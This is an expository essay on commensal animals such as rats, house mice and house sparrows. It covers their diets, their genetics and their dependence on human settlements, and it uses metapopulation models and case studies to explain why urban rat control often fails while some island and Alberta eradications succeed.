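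*Urban rats have less variable, higher protein diets* (Guiry and Buckley, 2018) compares the diets of urban and rural rats using isotopes in the bones of 86 brown rats that lived in or near Toronto between 1790 and 1890. About half came from five houses and a hospital in the town, and the rest from seven rural sites up to 75 km away. The isotope values below are in parts per thousand relative to a standard, with standard deviations.

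| | Town rats | Rural rats |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy nitrogen | 10.3 ± 0.9 | 8.2 ± 1.9 |
| Heavy carbon | −19.6 ± 0.9 | −19.0 ± 2.7 |
| Area covered on a graph of the two | 10.1 | 47.6 |

Local cattle and pigs averaged 6.6 for nitrogen. The town rats were about one step above them in the food chain, which suggests that they regularly ate meat or other animal products. Rural rats varied much more, and their values overlapped with those of wild raccoons and groundhogs. A few unusual rural rats had probably eaten stored maize, and they enlarge the area in the last row. But the nitrogen values of rural rats were twice as spread out as those of town rats, so the maize-eaters don't account for the whole difference.

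The town rats could have eaten dozens of different foods even though their bones gave similar measurements. Bone renews itself slowly, so each measurement is an average over much of a rat's life. A rat that ate bacon, cheese and bread on different days could have the same values as one that ate leftover stew every night. The measurements show only that the town rats ate a similar overall mix of plant and animal food.

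Guiry and Buckley interpret the rural results as a sign that individual rats specialised, but each rat may have eaten whatever was nearest and might have managed just as well on its neighbour's diet. Either way, brown rats could live on poorer food with less meat, which supports the assumption that a generalist's other foods can sustain it.

Rat bones from towns were about as uniform in the earlier part of the century as in the later part. Guiry and Buckley conclude that the food supply was reliable over the long term, which partly explains why rats do so well in towns. They could still have missed short famines, because even the better-dated finds were dated only to within 30 to 90 years, and a month of hunger barely changes a bone.

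Two rat species that can eat almost anything may still eat differently. *The ratting of North America* found that, away from fishing stations, brown rats ate more animal protein on average than black rats, although the researchers had expected the two diets to overlap widely. *Dietary niche breadth influences the effects of urbanization on the gut microbiota* found that two wild rodents, a field mouse and a vole, had broader diets in urban parks than in natural areas. The field mice may have added picnic scraps to their usual food.

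### The sparrow's genes

House sparrows may have changed genetically to suit human food. The best comparison is with the Bactrianus sparrow, a migratory Central Asian subspecies that still avoids settlements. Science Norway's *House sparrows and humans are old buddies* describes a study in which Mark Ravinet and his colleagues compared the two using the genomes of 120 birds from three Eurasian species. They estimated that house and Bactrianus sparrows separated about 11,000 years ago, and that house sparrows began to expand about 6,000 years ago, as farming spread.

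The team then looked for DNA that natural selection had recently changed in house sparrows but not in Bactrianus sparrows. When a useful gene variant spreads quickly, the DNA beside it spreads too, so the birds become unusually alike along that stretch. The stretch with the strongest signs of selection included *COL11A*, which affects skull development, and *AMY2A*, which belongs to a family of genes for amylase, an enzyme that digests starch.

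The skull gene and the digestion gene are neighbours, so selection on one could have carried the other along with it. House sparrows have sturdier skulls than Bactrianus sparrows, and Audubon's *How the House Sparrow Conquered the World Is Encoded in Its Genes* reports that the researchers suggest this helps them crack the tougher seeds of crops. The role of starch is less certain. Signs of selection near a digestion gene don't show that house sparrows digest starch better, and the researchers told Science Norway that they needed to do more work on the question.

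Studies of mammals provide some support for the starch explanation. Pajic, Pavlidis and colleagues (2019) found that several mammals had separately gained extra copies of the amylase gene, and that the number of copies was related to diet (*Independent amylase gene copy number bursts correlate with dietary preferences in mammals*). Janiak (2019) notes that animals living alongside people have multiple copies of the gene and a lot of amylase in their saliva (*Of starch and spit*). We can't tell from the number of copies alone whether these animals gained them before or after they began eating human food.

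If house sparrows did adapt to starch, the change may have broadened their diet rather than made them specialists, because a sparrow that digests wheat well can still eat grass seed and catch insects for its chicks. Giving up migration looks more like specialisation, because a bird that stays put needs food in the same place all winter. A summary of a talk by Ravinet from CIBIO, a Portuguese research centre, mentions larger brains in commensal sparrows, which would fit flexible behaviour.

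### Generalists or specialists on people?

City rats and house sparrows seem to be generalists in diet and behaviour but, to differing degrees, specialists in habitat. They can eat most of what people grow, store or throw away, and can adjust when that food changes, but they do best where people provide it. Peter Banks and a co-author, whom Guiry and Buckley cite, even argue that black rats are native to towns and alien only in the surrounding countryside.

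Specialising in human settlements is less restrictive than it sounds, since people have built them on every continent and in almost every climate. But it weakens the argument that generalists last longer, because the foods in a town don't fail independently. A rat that eats bread, bacon and cheese can survive a shortage of any one of them, but all three disappear if the people leave.

Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance each year that people abandon a town, and that the rats can't live there without them. The yearly risk of extinction becomes

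$$p = 0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.1^{k}.$$

With three foods, the rats' chance of lasting 200 years falls from 82% to 30%. Even an unlimited number of foods would raise it to only 37%. To do better, the rats would need food that doesn't come from people.

Brown rats seem better able than house sparrows to find food without people. Some rural rats near Toronto had diets like those of wild animals, though even these rats lived around farms and other settlements. Hanson and colleagues note that some house sparrow populations died out where people were no longer present.

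## Living alongside people

Some populations that live alongside people only tolerate them, while others benefit from them or depend on them. Separating these groups is a useful first step in asking whether living alongside people helps a species last. A house sparrow population that dies out when its village empties evidently depended on the villagers. A kestrel that roosts on an office block also lives among people, but it would probably manage without them.

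### Tolerating, benefiting and depending

*An Ecological and Evolutionary Framework for Commensalism in Anthropogenic Environments* (Hulme-Beaman, Dobney and colleagues, 2016) sorts populations by how much they overlap with people, how much they use what people provide, and how well they can compete in natural habitats nearby. Blue tits in gardens mostly tolerate people, since they move freely between gardens and natural habitats. Some wolves benefit from scavenging people's rubbish but can live without it. Black rats in northern Europe depend on people because they can survive there only in buildings. The paper coined the word "anthrodependent" for populations like these, which can't maintain themselves without human-made resources.

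Where an animal sleeps is a poor guide to how much it depends on people. Some brown rats on farmland travel 3 to 6 km in a night to feed at refuse sites, and many urban foxes have their dens on the edge of the area where they feed. Populations of the same species can also differ in how much they depend on people. The Eurasian tree sparrow lives close to people in East Asia but much less so in western Europe.

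*Understanding human-commensalism through an ecological and evolutionary framework* (Fawthrop, Cerca and colleagues, 2024) defines commensalism more strictly. A commensal population must depend on human resources over many generations, and it must differ genetically from the ancestral population that lived without people. A population counts as dependent if it would die out, or lose much of its range or numbers, without those resources. A black bear population that sometimes raids bins fails this test. Barn swallows can pass it with a single resource, the buildings they nest on, even though they probably don't eat human food.

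The genetic condition matters less for persistence. Rats that moved into a town last year and can't live outside it would die out with the town just as surely as sparrows whose ancestors adapted to farms thousands of years ago. The test for dependence also doesn't distinguish populations that would shrink without people from those that would die out. During Singapore's COVID-19 restrictions, the number of pigeons at open food centres fell by more than 50%, probably because people left less food. That fall is a sign of dependence, but the population still persisted, and some of the missing pigeons may only have gone to feed elsewhere.

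### How people keep a population going

People waste a lot of food. According to figures that Hulme-Beaman and colleagues collected, New Yorkers drop about 2.6 kg of food per person in the streets each year, and households throw away at least another 50 kg per person. A brown rat eats roughly 10 kg a year, so the street litter of four people could feed one rat, if the rat found all of it.

Biologists disagree about how steady this supply is. Fawthrop and colleagues describe human food as less seasonal than natural food, while Hulme-Beaman and colleagues argue that human environments are highly unstable. A harvest moves the grain from a field to a barn within days, and a merchant can then empty the barn without warning. Both descriptions can be right at different scales. A city produces waste all year, but the rats behind one restaurant lose their food when it closes.

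Animals that live on such a supply have to move when it moves and put up with crowding when it is plentiful. After a harvest, house mice leave the fields for grain stores and towns. They roam widely when they are scarce and form territories dominated by males when they are crowded. If each mouse always needed a large territory to itself, only a few could live in a full barn, and most of the food would go uneaten.

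Buildings also protect animals from the weather. In the cold, a small mammal must either stay under cover longer or eat more to keep warm. Wild rats in Liverpool were pregnant least often in the cold months, and New York has the fewest rats in midwinter. A heated cellar or a sewer makes winter easier and may let a species live in a climate that would otherwise kill it, as the black rat does in northern Europe.

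City rats also seem to have little to fear from predators. *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming* (Richardson, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which feral cats killed less than 1% of the rats they encountered or lived among, and another in which wild predators avoided the most densely populated parts of cities. Living near people doesn't fully protect animals from predators, since some cats live largely on commensal rodents, and Asian house shrews come indoors to eat insects.

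People carry animals to places the animals could not reach alone. *Tracking the Near Eastern origins and European dispersal*, an analysis of 829 mouse specimens from 43 archaeological contexts, infers that house mice had reached Cyprus as stowaways by 10,800 years ago. They didn't invade eastern Europe until about 6,500 years ago, or southern Europe until about 4,000 years ago, when larger settlements and exchange networks were developing.

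Puckett and colleagues point out that mice spread quickly with farming in parts of the eastern Mediterranean where early farming settlements were large, dense and long-lived. The mice did not follow farmers into the western Mediterranean or temperate Europe, where settlements were smaller and more scattered. They apparently needed places that could support them and enough traffic between those places.

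Finally, people build refuges that are expensive to search. Mice live in crevices, brown rats burrow and use sewers, and both can live behind a wall that the owner doesn't want to knock down. Suppose a town has ten infested buildings, and an inspector has an 80% chance of finding the rats in each one. The chance of finding all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A second, independent inspection of every building raises it to 66% but doubles the cost. The last few infestations are therefore the hardest to find, and the town can't remove the refuges without destroying buildings and drains that people need.

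### House mice before farming

Mice began living with people before farming began. The best evidence comes from Ain Mallaha, or Einan, a site in the Jordan Valley in northern Israel. People of the Natufian culture lived there between 15,000 and 11,500 years ago, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Mouse teeth show man lived in settlements 3,000 years earlier than thought*. They were hunter-gatherers, but they built small groups of stone houses and sometimes stayed in them for long periods.

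In *Origins of house mice in ecological niches created by settled hunter-gatherers* (2017), Weissbrod, Marshall and colleagues used mouse teeth to study how these settlements affected wildlife. Israel has two similar species of mouse, the house mouse and the short-tailed *Mus macedonicus*, which lives less closely with people. The team told them apart by the outline of a molar just over a millimetre long. *Ancient Urban Ecology Reconstructed from Archaeozoological Remains of Small Mammals* describes an earlier use of this method, in which researchers converted each outline into coordinates, compared it with the teeth of modern mice of known species, and discarded any tooth they couldn't assign to one species with at least 90% probability.

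Scientific American's *Of Mice and Men* reports that the 2017 study covered 372 teeth from five sites, spanning 200,000 years. The archaeologist Eitan Tchernov had excavated many of them, starting in the 1950s. He had already noticed that house mice were surprisingly common in hunter-gatherer settlements, but small samples could not yet be radiocarbon dated precisely.

The short-tailed mouse was the usual species in the area before people settled there. House mice became dominant in the settlements about 15,000 years ago, more than 3,000 years before the earliest known settled farming. Around 12,000 years ago, people left for about a thousand years and the short-tailed mouse returned, according to Science News Explores' *How the house mouse found its home*. Gizmodo reports that house mice recovered to 80% of the mouse population in the final Natufian phase, still before farming.

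The accounts differ on how far the house mice declined in between. Science News Explores describes them as leaving, while Washington University in St. Louis' *Mouse in the house tells tale of human settlement* describes a balance between the two species. The changing proportions of teeth show that people's movements affected which species did better, but it's hard to tell from them whether a few house mice stayed or others recolonised the site later.

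Climate could also explain part of the pattern. The Natufians moved around more in dry periods, so drought may have helped the short-tailed mouse directly. However, the team also studied living mice around the settlements of Maasai herders in southern Kenya, who were starting to settle for longer periods, as a model for settlements of different durations. Two species of spiny mouse live there, and the one with the longer tail did better in people's homes. This makes it more likely that settlement itself changes the competition between mice, though evidence from different species in modern Kenya can't rule out an effect of drought in ancient Israel.

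The Maasai don't store large amounts of grain, and the Natufians had only food waste and small stores of wild cereals and nuts. So mice don't seem to need large granaries to move in with people. Jeremy Searle, an evolutionary biologist who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that researchers had tended to think house mice needed the large grain stores that came with farming.

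At Ain Mallaha, house mice seem to have needed people partly because they faced a competitor. In New Zealand, which has few native competitors, some house mouse populations live without people. Whether a species depends on people can therefore vary between countries, even if its diet and breeding are much the same.

In *Mammal domestication and the symbiotic spectrum*, Dekel, Machluf and colleagues (2017) interpreted the study as a claim that the mice had been domesticated. But house mice seem to have spread and settled permanently alongside people without anyone choosing which ones bred, and Fawthrop and colleagues use the absence of deliberate selection to distinguish commensals from domestic animals.

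### Rats in modern cities

People have tried to get rid of city rats for centuries, and the effort now costs an estimated $500 million a year worldwide. To see whether it is working, Richardson and colleagues collected 7 to 17 years of public complaints and inspection records from 16 cities, 13 of them in the United States. Rat sightings rose in 11 cities, with the strongest trends in Washington, San Francisco, Toronto, New York and Amsterdam. They fell in Tokyo, Louisville and New Orleans, and showed no clear trend in Dallas or St Louis.

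The team measured each trend with the Mann-Kendall test, which checks whether later counts are usually higher than earlier ones. The score reflects how consistent a rise is, and a longer record can produce a higher score from the same rate of growth. Washington's score was three times Boston's, but its rats didn't necessarily multiply three times as fast.

The researchers then compared these scores with five characteristics of the cities. The percentages below are the share of variation in the scores that the five characteristics together explained.

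| Characteristic | Cities with stronger upward trends | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|---|
| Warming above the long-term average | Had warmed more | 40.7% |
| Vegetation cover | Had less vegetation | 34.3% |
| Human population density | Were more crowded | 19.4% |
| Economic output | No clear link | 3.4% |
| Average minimum temperature | No clear link | 2.3% |

Together, the characteristics accounted for 66% of the differences between cities, so warming accounted for about 27% of the total. These figures are uncertain because the analysis covered only 16 cities, and the more crowded cities also tended to have warmed more, so the two effects are hard to separate.

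If milder winters were causing the increase in rats, sightings should have grown most in winter. Richardson and colleagues found no such difference between months, and cities with colder winters did not have stronger upward trends. Warming may still help rats breed or find food, but the study doesn't show how. The links with crowding and building are easier to explain, since more people produce more food waste and more buildings provide more shelter.

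Complaints are an indirect way to count rats. Studies in Chicago, Barcelona and three Dutch cities found that complaint numbers closely matched estimates from trapping, and the team left out cities that had noticeably changed how they collected reports. Still, if residents gradually became more willing to report rats, complaints would rise even if the number of rats stayed the same.

Still, the results give little sign that modern control is wiping out brown rats, which have lived in some of these cities for a very long time.

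### A city as a set of sites

A city's rat population is made up of many small populations. *The Characteristics of Wild Rat (Rattus spp.) Populations from an Inner-City Neighborhood* found that rat density varied from one city block to the next. An exterminator may clear a bakery while rats in the warehouse next door keep breeding, and some of their young may later move into the bakery.

The ecologist Richard Levins published a simple model of this process in 1969. It records only whether each site is occupied, not how many animals live there. Let *p* be the share of all sites that are occupied and *h* the share that are habitable. Then *h* − *p* is the share that are habitable but empty.

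Occupied sites lose their populations at a rate *e* per year, which removes *ep* from the occupied share. They also send out colonists. Let *c* be the number of new populations that one occupied site would start in a year if every other site were habitable and empty. Some colonists reach sites that are already occupied or uninhabitable, so only a fraction *h* − *p* of these attempts add a newly occupied site. The total gain is *cp*(*h* − *p*), and

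$$\frac{dp}{dt} = c\,p\,(h-p) - e\,p.$$

The occupied share stops changing when gains equal losses. Apart from *p* = 0, where no site is occupied, this happens when *c*(*h* − *p*) = *e*, or

$$p^{*} = h - \frac{e}{c}.$$

This value is positive only if *ch* is greater than *e*. Otherwise, sites lose their animals faster than colonists can replace them, and the species disappears from the region. House mice may have faced this problem in early farming Europe, where small settlements would have made *h* low and limited traffic would have made *c* low.

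Suppose that every building in a town is habitable and that each infestation lasts five years on average, so *h* = 1 and *e* = 0.2. If rats spread mainly on foot and *c* is 0.25, they occupy 20% of the buildings in the long run. If people carry rats in carts and crates, raising *c* to 1.0, the rats occupy 80%. Each infestation still lasts five years on average, and its chance of lasting 200 years without a break is about 4 in a billion billion. Rats persist in the town because new infestations replace the ones that die out.

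Transport is only part of *c*, because colonists also have to survive and breed after they arrive. Colonizing an empty building is like a small invasion by a few founders. Fast breeding helps a commensal species each time it does this, even if its total numbers in the town hardly change.

### Why clearing single buildings fails

With *c* = 1.0 and 80% of buildings occupied, rats colonize an empty building at a rate of *cp* = 0.8 per year. So even if an exterminator kills every rat in one building, new rats arrive after about 15 months on average.

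The effect of a single large campaign doesn't last much longer. If the town clears half of its infested buildings at once, occupancy falls from 80% to 40%. Under the Levins equation, which has the form of logistic growth with *r* = *ch* − *e*, occupancy climbs back to 72% in less than three years.

Continuous clearing, which adds to *e*, works better, but the rats die out only if *e* rises above 1.0. To achieve that, the town must find and clear the average infestation within about 15 months. If *c* were 0.25, clearing each infestation about once every 20 years would be enough. The table shows the long-run effect of some other measures.

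| Situation | *h* | *c* | *e* | Buildings occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People carry rats around | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Clearing doubles the rate of local extinction | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Less transport halves colonisation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60% |
| The town makes half its buildings rat-proof | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 30% |
| Half are rat-proof and transport is low | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0% |

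Making half the buildings rat-proof also helps the other half, because they have fewer infested neighbours. Their own occupancy falls from 80% to 60%.

Experience in real cities fits this general pattern. New York greatly increased its use of rat poison between 2014 and 2019, but Richardson and colleagues found that sightings kept rising. An intensive poisoning campaign in Salvador, Brazil, barely reduced rat numbers. In late 2023 and early 2024, New York began requiring buildings in some neighbourhoods to put rubbish in containers instead of leaving bags on the pavement. Early data suggest that rat complaints there may have fallen, though it is too soon to know whether this will last. Richardson and colleagues recommend making cities less suitable for rats, which means lowering *h* in the model, rather than relying on poison.

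Real sites are less alike than those in the model. Colonists are more likely to reach the building next door than one across town, and some sites produce far more colonists than others. Some populations can't replace their own losses. Feral dogs living on refuse, for example, often last only because new strays keep joining them.

Richardson and colleagues warn that unequal rat control could create a similar pattern. If a city concentrates on its wealthier districts, rats from neglected ones will keep moving in. Exterminators would do better to treat connected buildings at the same time, starting with those the most rats come from.

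Like the earlier calculation for ten towns, the model assumes that sites lose their animals independently, but a town-wide food shortage would lower *h* everywhere at once.

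## What happens when human support changes or a rival arrives

A species that lives off people can lose its food or shelter when a town shrinks or farmers change their methods. It can also lose them to a competitor. Both have happened to black rats, house mice and house sparrows, and people have also tried to remove rats and mice. In several of these cases, a population that had lasted for centuries shrank or disappeared within a few decades.

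### The black rat after Rome

Archaeologists find black rat bones throughout the Roman Empire in layers from the 1st to the 5th centuries AD, but rarely beyond its northern borders. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the rats depended on the Roman economy, in which ships and carts moved goods in bulk between crowded settlements. As the Western Empire broke down from the 5th century, rat bones became scarcer, even in Italy. In the Balkans and Anatolia, where the Eastern Empire was still stable, black rats remained common until at least the 6th century.

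Part of this gap could reflect a lack of evidence, because archaeologists have studied few animal bones from the 5th to the 8th centuries in many regions. But black rats are rare even at early medieval sites where excavators recovered other small mammals. Yu and colleagues found in ancient DNA that one rat population replaced another in temperate Europe, which also points to a real decline.

The replacement wasn't complete. In the team's model, about 8% of the ancestry of medieval rats in temperate Europe came from Roman rats of western Europe. The researchers think the surviving Roman rats most likely lived in France or the Iberian Peninsula, in areas they had not sampled. The newcomers probably came from southern Europe.

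Yu and colleagues consider three causes. The end of large grain shipments would have deprived rats of food and transport. The plague that began in 541 probably infected rats that had never been exposed to the disease. The climate also cooled from the mid-6th century.

The timing slightly favours the economic explanation, because rat bones became scarcer before the plague and the cooling began. The grain weevil seems to have arrived in the northern provinces with the Romans, disappeared after the Roman period and returned in the Middle Ages. Plague among rats can't explain the weevil's disappearance, although a colder climate might. The causes may have combined, since towns with less grain traffic would have received fewer new rats after an epidemic. Yu and colleagues suggest studying rats from eastern towns that kept functioning after the plague arrived. If rats declined there too, trade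 is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Black rats reappeared at northern trading settlements in the 9th and 10th centuries. Some of these settlements, such as Birka in Sweden, lay well beyond the rats' Roman-era range. As towns and bulk trade grew again, the rats spread through most of Europe by the 13th century and reached southern Finland by the late 14th.

A rat population can also be largely replaced without a visible gap. Black rats lived at Buda Castle in Hungary in the 14th or 15th century and in the 17th, but the later rats got only about 18% of their ancestry from the medieval rats of central Europe. New rats may have come with the Ottomans, who occupied Buda in between.

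### Brown rats replace black rats

Black rats stayed widespread in Europe until at least the 18th century, then declined, most likely because the newly arrived brown rat competed with them. In Britain they have almost disappeared, and conservationists poisoned one of the last populations, on the Shiant Isles off Scotland, in the winter of 2015–16.

The change happened quickly in eastern North America. *The ratting of North America* used collagen to identify 88 black rats and 172 brown rats from settlements and shipwrecks. The wrecks give the most reliable dates because later rats couldn't burrow into a sunken ship. All the rats identified from six ships that sank between 1559 and 1718 were black rats. The earliest securely dated brown rat came from *Le Machault*, a French ship that sank off what is now New Brunswick in July 1760. Some brown rat bones found on land may be older, and a statistical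 estimate puts the species' arrival at around 1731.

Of 108 rat bones dating from after 1800, only two belonged to black rats. Even if brown rats arrived as early as the 1720s, they replaced black rats within a few decades in most of the places sampled. This happened from Newfoundland to New Orleans, so it doesn't seem to have depended on a particular climate.

It is harder to say why black rats lost, and bones alone can't settle the question. Brown rats ate a more protein-rich diet and seem to have left some of the black rats' plant-based food unused, yet black rats still declined. The researchers suggest that protein-rich food may have been especially important to the black rats that raised the most young. But brown rats could also have taken black rats' nest sites, driven them away or killed them, and changes in towns may have favoured brown rats.

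Black rats survived in some places, including Virginia and Louisiana. In others, they may have died out and later returned by ship. Householders in 1800 still had a permanent rat problem, but the rats were usually a different species.

*Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* describes how brown rats disappeared from nearly all mainland forests in the late 19th century, as black rats spread. Black rats climb better and make better use of food in trees, which probably gave them an advantage. But stoats, which readily kill brown rats, arrived at the same time, so we can no longer separate the effects of competition and predation.

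The brown rat prevailed over one rival in colonial ports but has recently lost ground to another in northern China. There, the Asian house rat has expanded across the Yellow River and partly replaced a native form of the brown rat. *Asian house rats may facilitate their invasive success through suppressing brown rats* lists a warmer climate and greater resistance to common poisons among the likely reasons.

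### The mice of St Kilda

St Kilda is a group of small islands about 65 km west of the Outer Hebrides in Scotland. By 1930 only 36 people lived there. A report written on the eve of their departure, now at the National Library of Scotland, describes a shortage of able-bodied men to crew the boats and cut turf. When the islanders left that August, they left behind two kinds of mouse that people had brought there, a house mouse and a field mouse, both larger than their mainland relatives.

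The house mouse soon died out. Naturalists still found some in 1931, and the University of St Andrews, which has a specimen in its museum, says the species survived for eight years after the evacuation. The museum attributes the extinction to the mouse's reliance on human settlements for food.

The field mouse is still there. In *Stable isotopes reveal the importance of seabirds and marine foods*, Bicknell, Walker and colleagues (2020) caught 591 of them between 2010 and 2012 and studied their diet from isotopes in their blood. Mice near the main seabird colonies got much of their food from seabirds, especially in the breeding season, though the isotopes can't show whether they killed the birds or scavenged them. Mice elsewhere on the island had much weaker signs of food from the sea, so the species could evidently also live where there were few seabirds.

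The loss of human food may not be the whole explanation. Fair Isle Bird Observatory's *Mice* suggests that after the evacuation, field mice moved into the house mice's habitat and somehow stopped the house mice from breeding, though it says the exact cause is not known.

Evidence from other islands makes competition plausible. House mice have done very well on remote islands in the Southern Ocean, where whaling ships brought them, according to *House mouse colonization patterns on the sub-Antarctic Kerguelen Archipelago*. They can therefore sometimes survive on a cold, isolated island without a permanent human population. They can also live alongside field mice where people remain. *Pests or prey?* reports similar numbers of the two at a Norse settlement on Westray in Orkney, and both still live on the island.

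After people left St Kilda in 1930, house mice had to survive without them while competing with field mice. Human food and buildings may have given the house mice an advantage until then. The opposite seems to have happened in Pompeii, where house mice became more common and field mice less so as the town grew, according to *Transmission of Zoonotic Diseases in the Daily Life of Ancient Pompeii*.

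These comparisons don't prove competition caused the extinction, because the islands also differ in food, weather and the number of mice. St Kilda's remoteness also mattered, because few boats that could have brought more house mice went there after 1930.

### The decline of the house sparrow

House sparrows have declined even where people have stayed. In Kensington Gardens in London, birdwatchers counted 2,603 in 1925, 885 in 1948, 544 in 1975, 46 in 1995 and 8 in 2000. Across the United Kingdom, numbers fell by about 70% between the late 1970s and the late 2010s. They have risen in Scotland and Wales since the mid-1990s, while the decline in England has been worst in the south and east.

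The house sparrow is still far from extinct in Britain. An assessment published in 2020 estimated that the United Kingdom had 5.3 million breeding pairs. In the Big Garden Birdwatch, a count that volunteers make every January, the average number of house sparrows per garden has fallen by about 60% since 1979, but the species was still the most frequently counted bird in 2025.

The loss of horses probably explains part of the early decline. Sparrows ate oats spilled from nosebags and undigested grain in dung, and both foods became scarce as motor vehicles replaced horses. In 1921, the ornithologist W. H. Bergtold blamed cars for the loss of sparrows in Denver. This explanation fits the fall in Kensington Gardens between 1925 and 1948, but not the collapse after 1975, because London had by then had few working horses for decades.

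In the countryside, farmers began to store grain more securely and leave less of it in the fields over winter. David Hole and other biologists studied farmland sparrows in southern England, partly by giving some extra food in winter. They concluded in 2002 that a winter food shortage was probably the main reason many rural populations had died out.

Sparrows in towns may have a different problem. Adults mostly eat seeds and scraps, but they feed insects to their chicks. Will Peach and his colleagues provided mealworms at about half of 66 sparrow colonies in London during several breeding seasons. The number of fledglings at those colonies rose by about 60%, but the number of breeding males hardly changed. A lack of insects therefore reduced breeding success but was not the main limit on the size of these colonies. Something else seems to have limited how many young birds survived and found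 a place to breed.

Disease may be one cause of the sparrows' decline. A study of 11 London colonies found that seven were shrinking and that, on average, 74% of the birds carried avian malaria. Young birds survived the winter less well where infections were heavier. This correlation doesn't show that malaria killed them, because birds weakened by hunger or pollution might also have heavier infections. Builders and homeowners have also sealed gaps under roofs where sparrows used to nest, and gardens have lost hedges and shrubs. Cats and sparrowhawks kill some birds. These causes could add up, and the main one probably differs from place to place.

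In North America, the Breeding Bird Survey, which counts birds along roads each year, recorded an 84% decline in house sparrows between 1966 and 2015. Changes in farming probably contributed there too, but a rival bird, the house finch, also played a part. House finches from western North America escaped or were released near New York around 1940 and spread through the east. House sparrows declined as the finches increased, and their numbers rose again when an eye disease killed many of the finches in the 1990s. Because sparrow numbers changed in both directions as finch numbers did the opposite, competition is a convincing cause of some of the decline. It can't explain most of it, though, because house sparrows have also declined where there are no house finches, including in Britain.

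An 84% decline over 49 years is a loss of about 3.7% a year. If a population of 80 million sparrows kept shrinking at that rate, it would take about 300 years to fall below 1,000.

### Removing rats and mice from islands

Islands provide the clearest evidence that people can end a long-established invasion. In 2022, Dena Spatz and her colleagues reported that about 88% of 1,550 attempts to remove introduced vertebrates from 998 islands had succeeded. Rats are among the most common targets, and an earlier review found that fewer than one in ten attempts against brown or black rats had failed, compared with about one in five against house mice. *Population dynamics and resource availability drive seasonal shifts* also notes that mice have historically been harder to remove than rats, though successes have become common.

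Brown rats had lived on South Georgia, a British island in the far South Atlantic, for about two centuries when helicopters began dropping poisoned bait there in 2011. House mice also lived in two small areas. The teams treated more than 1,000 square kilometres over several years. Glaciers divided the rats into separate populations, so rats did not immediately move back into cleared areas. The organisers declared the island free of rodents in 2018, after a search with trained dogs found none. The project cost about £10 million, or roughly £100 per hectare.

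Before the mouse campaign, biologists tested whether the mice would find and eat the bait. They scattered harmless dyed pellets on four plots, at 4 or 8 kg per hectare, and looked for dye in the mice they caught. According to the RSPB's *South Georgia Fieldwork Report* (2012), 37 of 38 mice had eaten the pellets. The other mouse may have come from outside the plot, since tagged mice had moved 75 to 178 metres.

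A sample of 38 can reveal a serious problem with the bait, but it can't show that every mouse will eat it. Even if 7% of mice normally missed the pellets, a trial of this size would find no such mice about once in every 16 attempts. A real campaign needs a far lower miss rate. If *N* animals each have an independent chance *m* of avoiding the poison, the chance of killing them all is

$$P(\text{no survivors}) = (1-m)^N.$$

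For an even chance of clearing 100,000 rats, *m* can be no more than about 1 in 144,000.

An eradication campaign can kill almost every animal and still fail. In 2011, a campaign poisoned the 50,000 to 100,000 Pacific rats on Henderson Island in the South Pacific. Biologists later estimated from the loss of genetic diversity that it killed about 99.9% of them, leaving only 60 to 80. Those survivors bred, and the island soon had large numbers of rats again. The survivors were not resistant to the poison, and DNA evidence showed that no new rats had arrived.

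Killing only some of the rats can still be worthwhile if it protects native animals at a critical time, but it needs repeating and may not produce the expected benefit. On the Scottish island of Rum, local poisoning reduced brown rat activity during the breeding season of the Manx shearwater, a seabird. *Unexpected involvement of a second rodent species makes impacts of introduced rats* reports that the shearwaters did not breed more successfully. Wood mice became more active when the rats declined, and shearwaters bred less successfully where the mice were more active. The mice may have been eating eggs or chicks, though the correlation doesn't prove it.

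Eradication is harder where people live, but still possible. Lord Howe Island, off eastern Australia, has a few hundred residents. In 2019, teams trying to eradicate its rats dropped bait from the air over the uninhabited areas and placed it by hand in and around the settlement. Residents found two rats in 2021, and searchers then caught dozens more before they could spread across the island. Without this search, the 2019 campaign would have failed.

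### Alberta and the cities

Alberta, a Canadian province larger than France, has kept brown rats from settling permanently for more than 70 years. Rats reached its eastern border from Saskatchewan in 1950. Officials recorded one infestation that year and 573 in 1955, but the number fell sharply after 1959. The province has had only a handful of infestations in most years recently.

Inspectors concentrate on a strip about 600 km long and 29 km wide along the eastern border, where they check farms and destroy any rats they find. Mountains to the west, forests to the north and thinly populated country to the south make it hard for rats to arrive from other directions. Residents must control rats on their property and cannot legally keep them as pets.

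Alberta's winters also help, because brown rats there can seldom survive away from buildings, so inspectors know where to look. In a large city, living around buildings protects rats because it gives them far more places to hide. Relying on people therefore makes a population easier to remove only when people can search the places it uses.

Alberta can't stop every rat from entering by truck or train, but it can find most infestations before they start others. Suppose that rats from outside start 20 infestations a year, and that each infestation starts an average of *R* more before inspectors destroy it. If *R* is below 1, the total settles at

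$$\frac{20}{1-R}$$

infestations a year. That is 40 when *R* = 0.5 and 200 when *R* = 0.9. If *R* is above 1, each round of infestations is larger than the last, and inspectors fall further behind. Finding rats early is therefore worth much more than the few animals it removes at the time.

The programme costs about C$500,000 a year, less than one cent per hectare, because most of the province never needs treatment. The spending has to continue, because rats could enter from Saskatchewan again if inspections stopped.

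Cities usually start with rats in many places, which makes the Alberta approach much harder. In 2017, New York announced a US$32 million plan to reduce rats by up to 70% in its worst-affected areas, but rat sightings there kept rising, as the earlier comparison of 16 cities found. In Budapest, a campaign in the early 1970s reduced rats to a very low level, and regular inspection kept them there for decades. Residents reported many more rats after the city changed contractors in 2018, which suggests that control had never become self-sustaining.

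### What makes removal possible

The costs below are approximate and cover different years and kinds of work, so they show the scale of spending but not value for money.

| Place | Can people reach every animal? | Can people stop animals returning? | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Georgia | Yes, with bait across the areas they occupied | Yes, by inspecting ships and cargo | Rats and mice removed | £10 million in total |
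| Henderson Island | Almost; 60 to 80 rats survived | Yes | Rats recovered | £1.5 million in total |
| Alberta | Usually, because infestations are small and near buildings | Partly, through border inspections | No permanent rat population | C$500,000 a year |
| New York | No; many live in places that are hard to search | No, because neighbouring sites have rats | Rats remain common | US$32 million for the 2017 plan |

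Removal must also outpace breeding. A short campaign makes this easier and gives resistance to the poison less time to spread.

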